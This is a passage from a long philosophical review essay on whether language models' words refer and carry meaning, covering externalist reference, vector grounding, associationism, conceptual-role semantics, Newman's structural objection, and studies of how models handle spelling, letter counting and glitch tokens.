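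They then extend the point to all words. Nothing about the shape of a word determines its meaning, and the same string can belong to different languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. They think that only a speaker's intentions can settle which conventions the speaker is following. These intentions don't have to be conscious or explicit. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and her intention consists in one of them, rather than the other, having led her to speak.

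Externalists could answer that Luke doesn't need a specific intention because he defers to the community. But Kripke himself required an intention to defer. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, even though they got the name from people who were. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need a very undemanding intention to use words as their community does. They leave open whether models can have this intention, and warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children, who can refer to things without being able to explain what reference is.

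The argument therefore depends heavily on whether models lack even these undemanding intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case that they do on how the systems work, but some of their evidence is poor. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true of the embedding, but the activations can differ between the two uses, as they do for "bank". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need a different argument to settle whether such a difference amounts to having two concepts.

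They also compare how Sita and a model would explain the way from Jackson Heights, a neighbourhood in Queens, to New York University. Sita answers from her belief that a certain subway line stops near the university. The model calculates probabilities for tokens, and they see no step in that process that involves a belief about Jackson Heights. But a description of Sita's brain as cells exchanging chemical signals would not mention Jackson Heights either, so a description at that level can't show whether a system has the belief. Their observation that a model may give contradictory answers on different runs is more relevant, because a speaker whose answer depends on chance seems to have no settled belief to express. This counts against a model having intentions mainly on questions where its answers vary.

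On this view, people still learn from chatbots because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text. If someone asks which mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, the user takes the word to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be useless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. They grant that a photocopy of a book has real meaning, because the copier preserves the meaning the author gave the text, but they argue that a language model does not copy in this way. They imagine a language with English grammar but completely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal numbers and outputs as one trained on English.

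That thought experiment shows that the model wouldn't be sensitive to the change in meaning, but not that its words would fail to refer. In Putnam's example, the speakers on Earth and Twin Earth were also alike inside, yet their words referred to different liquids because the speakers had different histories. An externalist would likewise expect the words of two identical models to refer to different things if the models were trained on texts with different histories.

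### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states, as well as the words it outputs, can be about anything. They call this the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. A model apparently goes from one list of numbers to another, much as Harnad's dictionary learner went from one symbol to another.

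They think that the debate has suffered because people use "grounding" for five different things, which they illustrate with the word "dog":

- Referential grounding connects a representation of "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptual or motor representations, such as a mental image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
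- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure that they understand "dog" in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as an entry about dogs in a database.

They hold that only referential grounding solves the problem. A mental image of a dog is another representation, so it too needs something that makes it an image of dogs. If that something is its resemblance to dogs, then the resemblance explains the reference, rather than the link between word and image. Linking a word to other words also leaves unexplained what any of them refer to. Two speakers can't agree that they both mean dogs unless their words can already mean something, and a database entry about dogs also needs something that makes it about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but he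 agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind.

This reasoning also applies to Harnad's own solution. Connecting the word "horse" to a sensory category may help a robot recognise horses, but it doesn't explain why the category is about horses. For the same reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that adding images to a model's training automatically gives its words referents. A model could learn which patterns of pixels go with which captions without representing anything beyond those patterns.

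The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Similarly, a heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is pumping, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past.

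Text-only training can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who perceive and act in the world wrote the text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a post about the paper, appeal mainly to the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards factual accuracy, internal states that help a model name the capital of Australia correctly will tend to survive because they carry information about Australia, and whether the answer is correct depends on Australia. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text is sometimes enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board position, because tracking it improves the predictions.

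A critic can object that the states may carry information about what raters think. Raters reward answers they believe to be accurate, so if a false belief is common among them, the states that survive training will be those that match the belief. This worry is smaller where the training uses a proof checker or runs a program to see whether it works, but those checks cover only a few of the things that models write about.

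Another objection, from a reader of the post, is that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is true, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree, since they say explicitly that a system can have internal states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The thermometer may even meet their conditions, because people make and keep thermometers that indicate the temperature correctly. *Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it has the real but modest effect of allowing a model's states to be wrong about the world, which a mere correlation cannot be.

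Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to the idea of reference that these theories share. Philosophers often speak of a word "hooking onto" a thing, as if reference were a line between one word and one object. Rhee points out that nobody can inspect such a line in another person. People judge whether a speaker is referring to Paris by how the speaker answers questions, accepts corrections, distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas and returns to the topic later. He therefore proposes that reference is a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social practices through which a word or a whole discourse can come to be about a particular subject.

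On this proposal, language models lack the human parts of such a profile, such as perception and personal memory. But human practice has left traces in language, and training may turn these into stable numerical relations inside the model. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. The proposal is useful because it addresses how a model brings up the relevant knowledge about Paris in one context and suppresses it in another, which a chain of uses leaves out. However, the case of Luke is a problem for the proposal as an account of what fixes the referent. His profile for "Peano" is almost empty, and the one substantial item in it fits Gödel. A profile is therefore a better measure of how well someone understands a name than of whom the name refers to.

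### Who denies what

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the literature into five positions. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential meaning, which concerns relations between text and the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for example, hold that the meaning of many words lies in the roles that concepts play in relation to one another, so they can accept that models have inferential meaning without accepting that they have referential meaning.

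| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Some of those whom Søgaard places here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | yes | no | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | yes | yes, through a similarity between the model's internal map and other maps of the world | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| 4 | yes | yes, through chains of human use | Mandelkern and Linzen |
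| 5 | yes | only for chatbots that learned from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard thinks it is hard to maintain that language models have no semantics. Models are too small to have memorised most of their training text, and they can handle new sentences, so they must have learned something about how pieces of text relate to each other. He suspects that people who say models have no semantics really mean that their words don't refer. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye, at least, make the stronger claim, since they deny even that "and" in a model's output expresses conjunction.

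Søgaard's main objection to the fifth position supposes a text predictor so good that training on human feedback changes none of its parameters. The copy that went through this training would refer and the untouched copy would not, although nobody could tell them apart. Søgaard finds this absurd. It is less strange to anyone who accepts Twin Earth, where speakers who are alike inside refer to different things because their histories differ. The label also fits Coelho Mollo and Millière imperfectly, since they allow that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference.

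Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both chatbots and plain text predictors have inferential and referential meaning. On this view, reference comes partly from internal structure and partly from chains of use, and he expects colour words to rely mainly on the structure and proper names mainly on the chains. This is plausible for names, since nothing in Luke's head could have led to Peano. For colours, it depends largely on what counts as reference. Søgaard's evidence is that the internal maps of language models line up with those of other languages and of vision systems, which he calls weak referential semantics. But by the reasoning that ruled out sensorimotor grounding, a match between two sets of representations doesn't show what connects either of them to the world.

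### A referent without a grasp of it

If words inherit their reference, then "Finland" in Claude's answer refers to Finland, and readers can check whether the answer is true. It doesn't follow that Claude knows what Finland is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar human case. Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but can't tell which kind of bat the speaker meant. When she later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, "bat" means whatever the speaker meant, so she passes on a claim without knowing what it is.

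Inheriting a word's reference requires very little of a speaker, so it reveals very little about the speaker. A sentence about Peano cut from a newspaper and pinned to a wall is still about Peano, though the wall doesn't understand it. Mandelkern and Linzen also require the speaker to belong to a community and perhaps to have an implicit intention to use words as the community does. But whether a model meets those requirements depends on what the model is like, and we can't learn that from the history of its words. Their argument removes a reason for denying that the model's words refer, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands them.

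A botanist and a person who can't tell elms from beeches both refer to elms when they say "elm". They differ in whether they can recognise an elm, what they can infer about elms and which mistakes they would notice. A language model could also refer to elms when it uses the word, so finding out how well it understands the word requires testing abilities like these.

A model's internal states may also not match the words it produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models divide the world in ways that don't correspond to human concepts. A model's word "dog" could then refer to dogs because of how people have used the word, while the internal state that produced it tracked some other category useful for prediction.

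If a model's words keep their human meanings, then when it writes that red feels warm to it, "feels" refers to the kind of experience people have. The sentence would be false, rather than meaningless, if the model had no experiences. Keeping human meanings therefore allows a model's descriptions of itself to be true or false, but gives no reason to believe them.

The word "I" adds a difficulty that "Finland" does not. Baggio and Murphy doubt that "I" in a model's output has a suitable referent, since it might stand for the model, for the character it is playing or for nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related question of whether content in a system that combines several models with memory and tools belongs to one component or to the whole system. A researcher who wants to check "I experience Finland as quiet" therefore has to decide first which system's states to measure, a step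 that isn't needed to check whether Finland has lakes.

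## Is a concept more than its associations?

A botanist and a person who can't tell an elm from a beech refer to the same trees when they say "elm", so the difference in what they understand must be in their heads. One of the oldest theories of the mind is that it contains associations. If that theory is right, a system that has learned which words go together has learned most of what they mean, and it is no criticism to say that it learned only associations.

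### What a link leaves out

Associationism holds that experience links ideas, and that thinking consists largely of one idea bringing up the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* explains that, for David Hume, two ideas become linked when the experiences behind them resembled each other, occurred close together, or were cause and effect. Someone who has often seen salt and pepper together will think of one when the other comes up, without using a rule or reasoning.

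The psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus gave the idea its best-known modern form in 1975. In their theory of spreading activation, concepts are nodes in a network. Reading "lion" activates its node, and the activation spreads along links to other nodes, weakening as it goes, so "tiger" is partly active before the reader sees it. Psychologists test for this by timing how quickly people can say whether a string of letters is a word. If someone who has just read "mouse" recognises "cursor" as a word faster than "toaster", the psychologist infers a link between "mouse" and "cursor". A link can be stronger in one direction than the other. "Toucan" may bring up "green" more readily than "green" brings up "toucan", because "green" also leads to grass, tea and many other things.

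A link of this kind is a causal relation between ideas in someone's mind, and it is neither true nor false. A person can link "green" with "toucan" without thinking that toucans are green, but a person who thinks that a particular toucan is green is right or wrong about that bird. A set of links also doesn't distinguish the thought that Audrey wronged Max from the thought that Max wronged Audrey, since both contain the same three ideas.

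Associations also respond to different things than beliefs do. If someone offered you $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper, or proved to you that the two have nothing to do with each other, "salt" would still bring "pepper" to mind. Repeatedly encountering one without the other may weaken the association.

Even Collins and Loftus needed more than spreading activation. Activation spreads from "robin" to both "bird" and "worm", so activation alone can't show that a robin is a bird and not a worm. Their network therefore holds much of its knowledge in labels on its links, such as "is a", and a separate decision process examines those labels.

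People who call a language model an association network usually mean one without labels. A model does consist of units joined by weighted connections, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such a network can implement a classical computer, which manipulates symbols by rule. So having weighted connections doesn't settle whether a model's concepts are merely associated. The same entry describes how Lake and Baroni (2023) trained neural networks on many related tasks until they could interpret new combinations of familiar elements much as people do. Critics of associationism had long said that such networks couldn't generalise systematically.

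### Pet fish

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against association-like theories of concepts based on how concepts combine. People who understand "green birds" also understand "cuddly giant green birds", although they have probably never seen the phrase. The usual explanation is that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together, a principle called compositionality.

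A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish might be a trout. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so it can't be worked out by combining the two. The meaning of "pet fish" does follow from its parts, since a pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish. In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) argue that concepts can't be prototypes, which are summaries of what typical members of a category are like, because prototypes don't combine the way concepts do. The same argument applies to associations. "Pet fish" may remind someone of fairgrounds, where people win goldfish, though neither "pet" nor "fish" does so alone.

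The argument shows that a concept can't be *only* a prototype or a bundle of associations. People may still have both a prototype and something that composes, and they may have learned about goldfish separately, by keeping them or hearing about them. A language model can also learn about goldfish separately, because "pet fish" is a common phrase. Its answer to "name a typical pet fish" is therefore poor evidence about whether its concepts compose, and its answers about new combinations are better evidence.

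Fodor himself thought that a concept is fixed by what it is about. *Informational atomism versus inferential role semantics (1999)* explains that, on this view, a concept that didn't apply to dogs would not be the concept of a dog, and that someone who mistakes a fox for a dog still has the concept but has misapplied it. Fodor called the theory informational atomism. "Informational" refers to the lawful connection between a concept and what it is about, and "atomism" to the claim that a thinker could have the concept of a dog without any other particular concept, even "animal".

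This theory explains how a toddler and a vet can both think about dogs. It has more trouble with pairs such as "water" and "H₂O", which refer to the same thing but differ in sense. For language models, the theory leads back to the vector grounding problem, because whether a model has the concept of a dog then depends on whether an internal state is connected to dogs in the right way.

### Meaning as a role

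Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, defines conceptual-role semantics as the view that the meaning of a representation is its role in a thinker's perception, thought and decisions, including the role it would have had in other circumstances. The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who will infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and will infer either part from the whole, has grasped "and" without needing to have encountered any object. "Force", "mass" and "momentum" are similar, because nobody can define one without using others from the same group. Students learn these words by using them to solve problems.

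Fodor thought that roles fail in the same way as prototypes. Someone may infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" without thinking that rattling things or snakes are dangerous, so the role of the phrase doesn't follow from the roles of its parts. Block offers two replies. A defender can say that "rattlesnakes are dangerous" is a belief about rattlesnakes and not part of what the words mean, but this requires a principled line between meaning and belief, and W. V. Quine gave famous reasons to doubt that there is one. Alternatively, the role of "snake" can include its role in sentences that also contain "rattling". Then every belief about snakes affects the meaning of "snake", and two people who disagree about snakes mean slightly different things by the word, though perhaps it is enough for their meanings to be similar.

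Another problem is that some of the inferences people actually make are mistaken. Someone who regularly calls coyotes dogs may be wrong about dogs, or may use the word "dog" to cover coyotes too. A theory that derives meaning from a thinker's dispositions needs a way to tell which, and Block concedes that his side has more a framework than a finished theory. Anyone who infers a language model's concepts from its answers faces the same choice whenever the model is consistently wrong about something.

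Many defenders combine roles with reference in a two-factor version. An internal role distinguishes "Superman" from "Clark Kent", while an external factor makes both names refer to the same person. Block and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, can also mean the same thing by "water tastes great" in one respect, although sights and sounds play no part in Keller's thoughts about water. This version suits language models well because training could supply the role and, if a model's words inherit their reference, human usage could supply the referent.

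But Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors, inferential role and truth conditions. What prevents a sentence from having the inferential role of "water is greenish" and yet being true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block answers that the theory doesn't have to prevent this, and that anyone who believes in both factors can ask the same question. This is fair, but it means a model could inherit the reference of "elm" while its inferences about elms fitted some other tree.

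In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use conceptual roles to answer critics who say that text-trained models have no meanings. They first argue that reference matters less than these critics assume. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and people can think about a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, or an aphid-sized accordion, which doesn't exist. A postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for very large packages, would still be a stamp, because people would pay for it and attach it to something they wanted delivered. When credit cards changed the concept of payment, the concept of a stamp changed with it, and everybody knew at once that they could buy stamps with a credit card.

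These examples show that reference is not the whole of meaning, and that is all Piantadosi and Hill claim. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. In their view, "water" already meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept. Giving a text-only model a camera would likewise enrich concepts that already had meaning.

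They also conclude that researchers can't tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. The result of that examination depends a good deal on what "relate" means.

### Two kinds of relation

Words can be related by how they occur and by what follows from what. The two often come apart:

| Words | How they occur | What follows |
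|---|---|---|
| salt, pepper | often together | nothing about one from the other |
| hot, cold | in very similar surroundings | if the tea is hot, it isn't cold |
| murdered, died | often in the same reports | anyone who was murdered died, but not the reverse |
| alleged thief, thief | often in the same reports | an alleged thief may not be a thief |

Barenholtz says that a model stores "pure relations", by which he means where words tend to appear among other words. When Block talks about roles, he mainly means inferences. Someone can therefore agree with Barenholtz that a model has only relations, and with Block that relations constitute meaning, but still deny that the model has meanings, because its relations are the wrong kind.

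Piantadosi and Hill move quickly between association and conceptual role. They write that once a model finds it probable that stamps are "affixed" to letters so that they can be "delivered", it has acquired important pieces of conceptual role. A sceptic will say that it has only learned a fact about three words. The same objection applies to some of their other evidence. They cite work showing that distances between word vectors match people's judgments of similarity, but "hot" and "cold" can be close together in such a space even though they are opposites. Their better evidence is that models answered factual questions, continued stories coherently and solved quantitative problems. It is hard to do these things reliably without keeping track of which claims follow from others.

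They argue that predicting words might teach a system about inferences because people's concepts generated the text and left traces in it, much as gravity left traces in the moon's movements that let people work out a theory of it. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never been given a zinc ion, but it often placed the surrounding parts of a protein exactly as if one were there. AlphaFold learned from the measured positions of atoms, which are much more direct evidence about proteins than most text is about its subject. Still, the example shows that a network can pick up the effects of something missing from its data, so knowing that a model was only trained to predict words isn't enough to determine which relations it has learned.

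### Three things called "the thing itself"

A reader may accept that a model makes all the right inferences and still feel that it lacks the thing itself. For cinnamon, "the thing itself" could mean the bark, the ability to recognise it, or the experience of smelling it.

A person born without a sense of smell can refer to cinnamon and recognise it by its colour and its rolled sticks. An electronic nose can recognise cinnamon from the molecules in the air, but few people think it experiences the smell. A cook who loves the smell may walk past a cinnamon tree without recognising it.

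Bender and Koller's octopus, which learned English from telegraph signals, couldn't pick out a coconut on a beach. Piantadosi and Hill agree, and compare it to a person who can't pick out water by its chemical composition. That is a reasonable reply about recognition, since people also differ in what they can recognise. It is less convincing about experience, because more inferences about coconuts won't obviously supply the taste of one. A sceptic about reference will also object that the octopus's word "coconut" doesn't refer to coconuts in the first place, because its signals could equally well be about something else.

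### Four hues on a circle

Imagine a learner who has never seen a colour but knows from text how far apart the names of four hues are. The learner then gets a chart showing how far apart the hues themselves are, without the names. Can the learner match each name to its hue?

If red, yellow, green and blue are spaced 90 degrees apart on a circle, in that order, a learner who knows only the distances between them can tell that red is opposite green, but not which hue is red. Rotating the names by a quarter turn moves each one to the next hue and leaves every distance unchanged. So does a reflection that swaps yellow with blue. Of the 24 ways to assign four names to four hues, eight fit the distances perfectly. These are four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four reflections.

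Unequal spacing removes the problem. Put red at 0 degrees, yellow at 50, green at 130 and blue at 250. The distances, measured the shorter way round, are now:

| | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50 | 130 | 110 |
| yellow | | 80 | 160 |
| green | | | 120 |

The six distances are all different, so moving any name changes at least one of them, and only one of the 24 assignments fits. Measured colour spaces are uneven too, so the symmetry of an ideal colour circle is not a good reason to think relations could never single out red.

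However, the learner had a chart and knew that the words were about colours. Suppose a 360-kilometre road circles a lake, with towns at kilometres 0, 50, 130 and 250. The shortest distances between the towns along the road are the same six numbers as in the table, so the learner could not have told from the numbers alone whether "red" was a hue or a town.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman showed that one doesn't need to find a suitable lake. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world outside our minds. He compared such knowledge to "the kind of things a blind man could be told about a picture".

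Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other system's relation. We can pair a shoe, a lemon, the Moon and the number 7 with the four hues, and define the "distance" between any two of these objects as the distance between their partners. The four objects then have the same structure as the hues. This works for any collection with the right number of members. So if we know only that some relation among these things has a given structure, we know only how many things there are.

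The obvious reply is that this "distance" is made up. Newman considered a version of this reply that separates real relations from fictitious ones, which are just lists of the pairs they hold between. He answered that once the objects have names, it is easy to find relations that are not lists, such as "denoted by letters of different alphabets". The defender then has to call such relations trivial and say that the world's real structure comes from an important one. But if all we know about the relations is their pattern, we can't tell which of them is important. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as events being next to each other in space and time. He added that someone could then ask why we shouldn't know other things directly as well, a possibility Russell wanted to rule out.

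For a language model, the objection is that its vectors match colours, towns and countless other things under one relation or another, so the match can't be what makes the vectors represent colours.

### Natural relations, causes and use

*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements (2023)* contains one reply. Newman's result applies to the claim that *some* relation gives the right structure. If a researcher specifies the relation in advance, such as similarity between vectors on one side and similarity between colours as people judge it on the other, the claim can turn out false, so such findings aren't trivial. But it is the researcher, with access to both sides, who specifies the relation.

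The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that where two interpretations of someone's words fit equally well, the one that uses more natural properties is correct. This rules out the shoe and the lemon, but not the towns, because road distance is at least as natural as likeness of hue. A larger vocabulary helps with the towns, because another natural domain that matches tens of thousands of words in all their relations is much harder to imagine than a lake with four well-placed towns.

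The causal reply is that a model's vectors for colour words have their pattern because people looked at coloured things and wrote about them. No lake helped produce that pattern. This answers Newman, who said that structure alone isn't enough, by adding the structure's causal history. Søgaard has sometimes hoped for a more direct answer. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate (2024)* quotes his argument that if our minds roughly mirror the world, and word vectors mirror our minds, the vectors must mirror the world as well. But the errors in rough matches can add up, so the vectors may not mirror the world even roughly. Even if the argument worked, it would establish only a match, and everyone in the debate, including Søgaard's critics, accepts that a match alone isn't enough.

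Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a system represents something through a structural match if it succeeds at its tasks because of that match. A match that the system does not use is not enough. For example, neurons might differ slightly in colour, and the differences might happen to match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its neurons. Similarly, distances in a frog's brain activity might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

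His approach reveals a rival explanation that naturalness and size can't rule out. The statistics of colour words resemble the structure of colour, so a model could succeed by matching the statistics and match the colours only as a side effect. Williams separates the two explanations by asking what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by writing "Warsaw", because people would keep writing it, but the same answer would be a failure for a model whose later training rewarded true answers.

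That difference doesn't settle what happens inside the model, since a pure text predictor might still track the facts to predict the text. So Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers would adjust a model's internal geometry towards the real relations between countries and capitals, then separately towards the patterns of the text, and compare the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two differ, such as Australia, whose name may well occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra. He describes experiments that come close, but none that compares both adjustments. Without that comparison, a finding that a model's vectors match the world doesn't rule out that only their match with the text affects performance.

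### What assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues approached the question mathematically. They noticed that texts contain assertions, such as a programmer's statement that x must equal y, which tell a reader that two expressions have the same value, though not what the value is. They imagined a learner who can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and who always gets a true answer. After a finite number of questions, the learner has to store a representation of each expression. Using only these representations, the learner must then be able to tell whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

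If each expression keeps the same value in every context, the learner can always succeed. For a given expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and stores the first that does. It might store "4" for both "2+2" and "5−1", for example. The search always ends because the list of strings includes the expression itself.

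If values can change with context, there are classes of languages for which no learner is guaranteed to succeed. Suppose each language in a class contains a test that is true whenever a number n is below a hidden limit, except for one language that has no limit. A learner that tries some numbers and always gets "true" cannot tell whether there is no limit or the limit is above the largest number it tried, so whatever it stores will be wrong for one of these languages.

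The negative result is less damaging to language models than it may sound, because it rules out only a guarantee of being right in every context, for every language in the class. A learner who was right about all numbers up to a billion would still fail, and so would a person restricted to the same questions. The positive result is also limited, since real texts state few equalities outright, some of those are false, and the values of words such as "here" and "she" constantly change. Even the successful learner finds out only which expressions have the same value. It would store the same strings if the numbers were replaced throughout by something else with the same pattern, so Newman's objection applies to it as well.

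### Are interacting features understanding?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks critics overlook what the models do. In lectures, he has described how a model turns words into features and uses the interactions between those features to predict the next word. He thinks understanding consists of these interactions, in people as well as in models. In one of his examples, a sentence uses an invented verb for what a woman did to a man with a frying pan. Listeners guess at once that she hit him, because the features of the other words rule out most other meanings.

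Hinton traces the idea to a tiny network he trained in the 1980s on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship such as "mother", the network had to produce the right relative. The names were arbitrary codes, but some of its units came to respond to generation, nationality or branch of the family. It could then answer most of the few questions Hinton had kept out of its training. This is already more than association, because the features worked together like the rule that anyone's mother is one generation above them.

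But Hinton's two family trees had the same structure. The network distinguished the families, though nothing it learned made one English and the other Italian. If understanding kinship means being able to reason about it, the network had a little understanding, and a model trained on most of the internet could have a great deal. The example doesn't support the idea that interacting features also connect a word to the thing it refers to, and it has no bearing on experience.

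Barenholtz also thinks that people and models work alike, but he draws a nearly opposite lesson. He denies that a model's vectors contain any meaning, and argues that human language doesn't work by describing reality either. On his account, words get their meaning from the further words, mental images and, eventually, coordinated action that they generate. The success of language models shows that language contains enough structure for a system to continue it without seeing anything, but not that people rely on that structure alone. One reader of his essay objected that children learn "mummy" by hearing their caregivers use the word for a particular person.

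His account also includes images and actions, not just relations between words. Someone who hears that there is a chair in the living room can go and sit on it. If there is no chair, the sentence was false, even if the conversation continued naturally.

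## Do models' descriptions of tokens and concepts match how they use them?

Someone who knows what a chair is can do more than define the word. Researchers can test a text-only model's understanding with tasks other than description, such as counting the letters in "strawberry" or finishing a poem in a rhyme scheme it has just explained. If a model describes a word or concept correctly but then misuses it, the description was poor evidence that the model had grasped the concept.

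### Spelling without letters

Language models don't receive the letters in a word, so they don't literally have even its shape, which critics often say is all they have. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the missing letters as the reason models couldn't, until recently, say how many r's are in "strawberry". Yet models can often spell words correctly.

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether the embeddings of several older models contain information about spelling. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Half of the test tokens contained it. They kept all forms of a word in the same set, either training or test, so the probe couldn't succeed by having seen a near-copy. The probe scored highest on GPT-J, with 93.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises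 both missed letters and false alarms. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it scored about 48.

Grammar explains some of this. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so learning from context that a token is an adverb helps a model predict that it contains a "y". But a probe given only grammatical information did little better than chance, scoring 61 at most.

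The other explanation is that the tokeniser cuts the same word in different ways. In the GPT vocabulary, "dictionary" is one token when a space precedes it and otherwise two, "d" and "ictionary". The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". All of these occur in similar contexts, and learning the letters in each piece is an efficient way to relate them. To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text with some words randomly re-cut. Re-cutting 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, while re-cutting half lowered it to 62.3. The effect was small, and they didn't repeat the experiment with a full language model.

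A probe shows that an embedding contains information, but not that the model can use it. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested use directly by giving openly available chat models of 7 to 132 billion parameters a set of exercises, each with four worked examples. The models were very good at spelling out a common word with spaces between the letters. They were much worse at saying whether a word contained a particular letter, even though the spelling gives the answer. They had little trouble saying whether a sentence contained a particular word, so the form of the question did not cause the difficulty.

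Other exercises gave similar results. In one, the models had to insert a letter after every occurrence of another letter. Command-R+, one of the larger models, scored 72.8 percentage points lower on this than on the same exercise with whole words. Most models also did no better than chance at choosing which of two words was spelled more like a third. When asked which was closer in meaning, all but one of them answered correctly 76% to 93% of the time. Edman and colleagues suspect that the spelling exercise resembled something in the training data. If so, the models had learned to produce spellings without learning much about what can be inferred from them.

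### Counting the r's

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to count the r's correctly in a significant share of 7,790 English words. Tokenisation, the usual explanation, is only part of the cause, because it makes counting letters indirect but not impossible. Suppose a tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A model that had stored the number of r's in each token would only need to add 1, 0 and 2. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this method works in general, because a letter's count in a text is the sum of its counts in the tokens, and a finite table could hold the counts for every token in a finite vocabulary.

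In *CharBench* (2025), models' accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser split the word, which suggests that part of the difficulty is keeping count. Doubled letters may cause extra trouble, because a tokeniser can merge them into one token. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses doubled letters to make a harder test for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each of its 10,000 words contains the target letter at least three times and has at least one doubled letter. A model can avoid both problems by first writing the word with spaces between its letters, which usually gives each letter its own token.

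By late 2025 the leading models gave the right number of r's in "strawberry" but sometimes got similar questions wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes screenshots from 16 November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 gave wrong answers to slight variations on the question. Google's Gemini failed when the word had an extra "r" and the question contained a distracting parenthesis. The paper offers further screenshots, from January 2026, as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. The screenshots all came from deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't give a failure rate, and they aren't evidence about models released later. They do illustrate why a famous question makes a bad test, since a model can give the answer without counting anything once it is in the training text.

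Counting the letters in "strawberry" has little to do with knowing what a strawberry is, since a person can do either without the other. The letter-counting results matter here because they concern a model's statements about its own tokens. A model could say that "strawberry" has two r's even if its embeddings contained enough information to give the right number. Such a statement is not read directly from the embedding, and there is no reason to assume that a model's statements about meanings are.

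### Tokens that mean nothing

Some tokens appear so rarely in training text that models have almost no context from which to learn their use. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to these "glitch tokens" in early 2023. When they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it wrote "distribute". Responses to other glitch tokens included claims not to have heard the word, changes of subject and insults.

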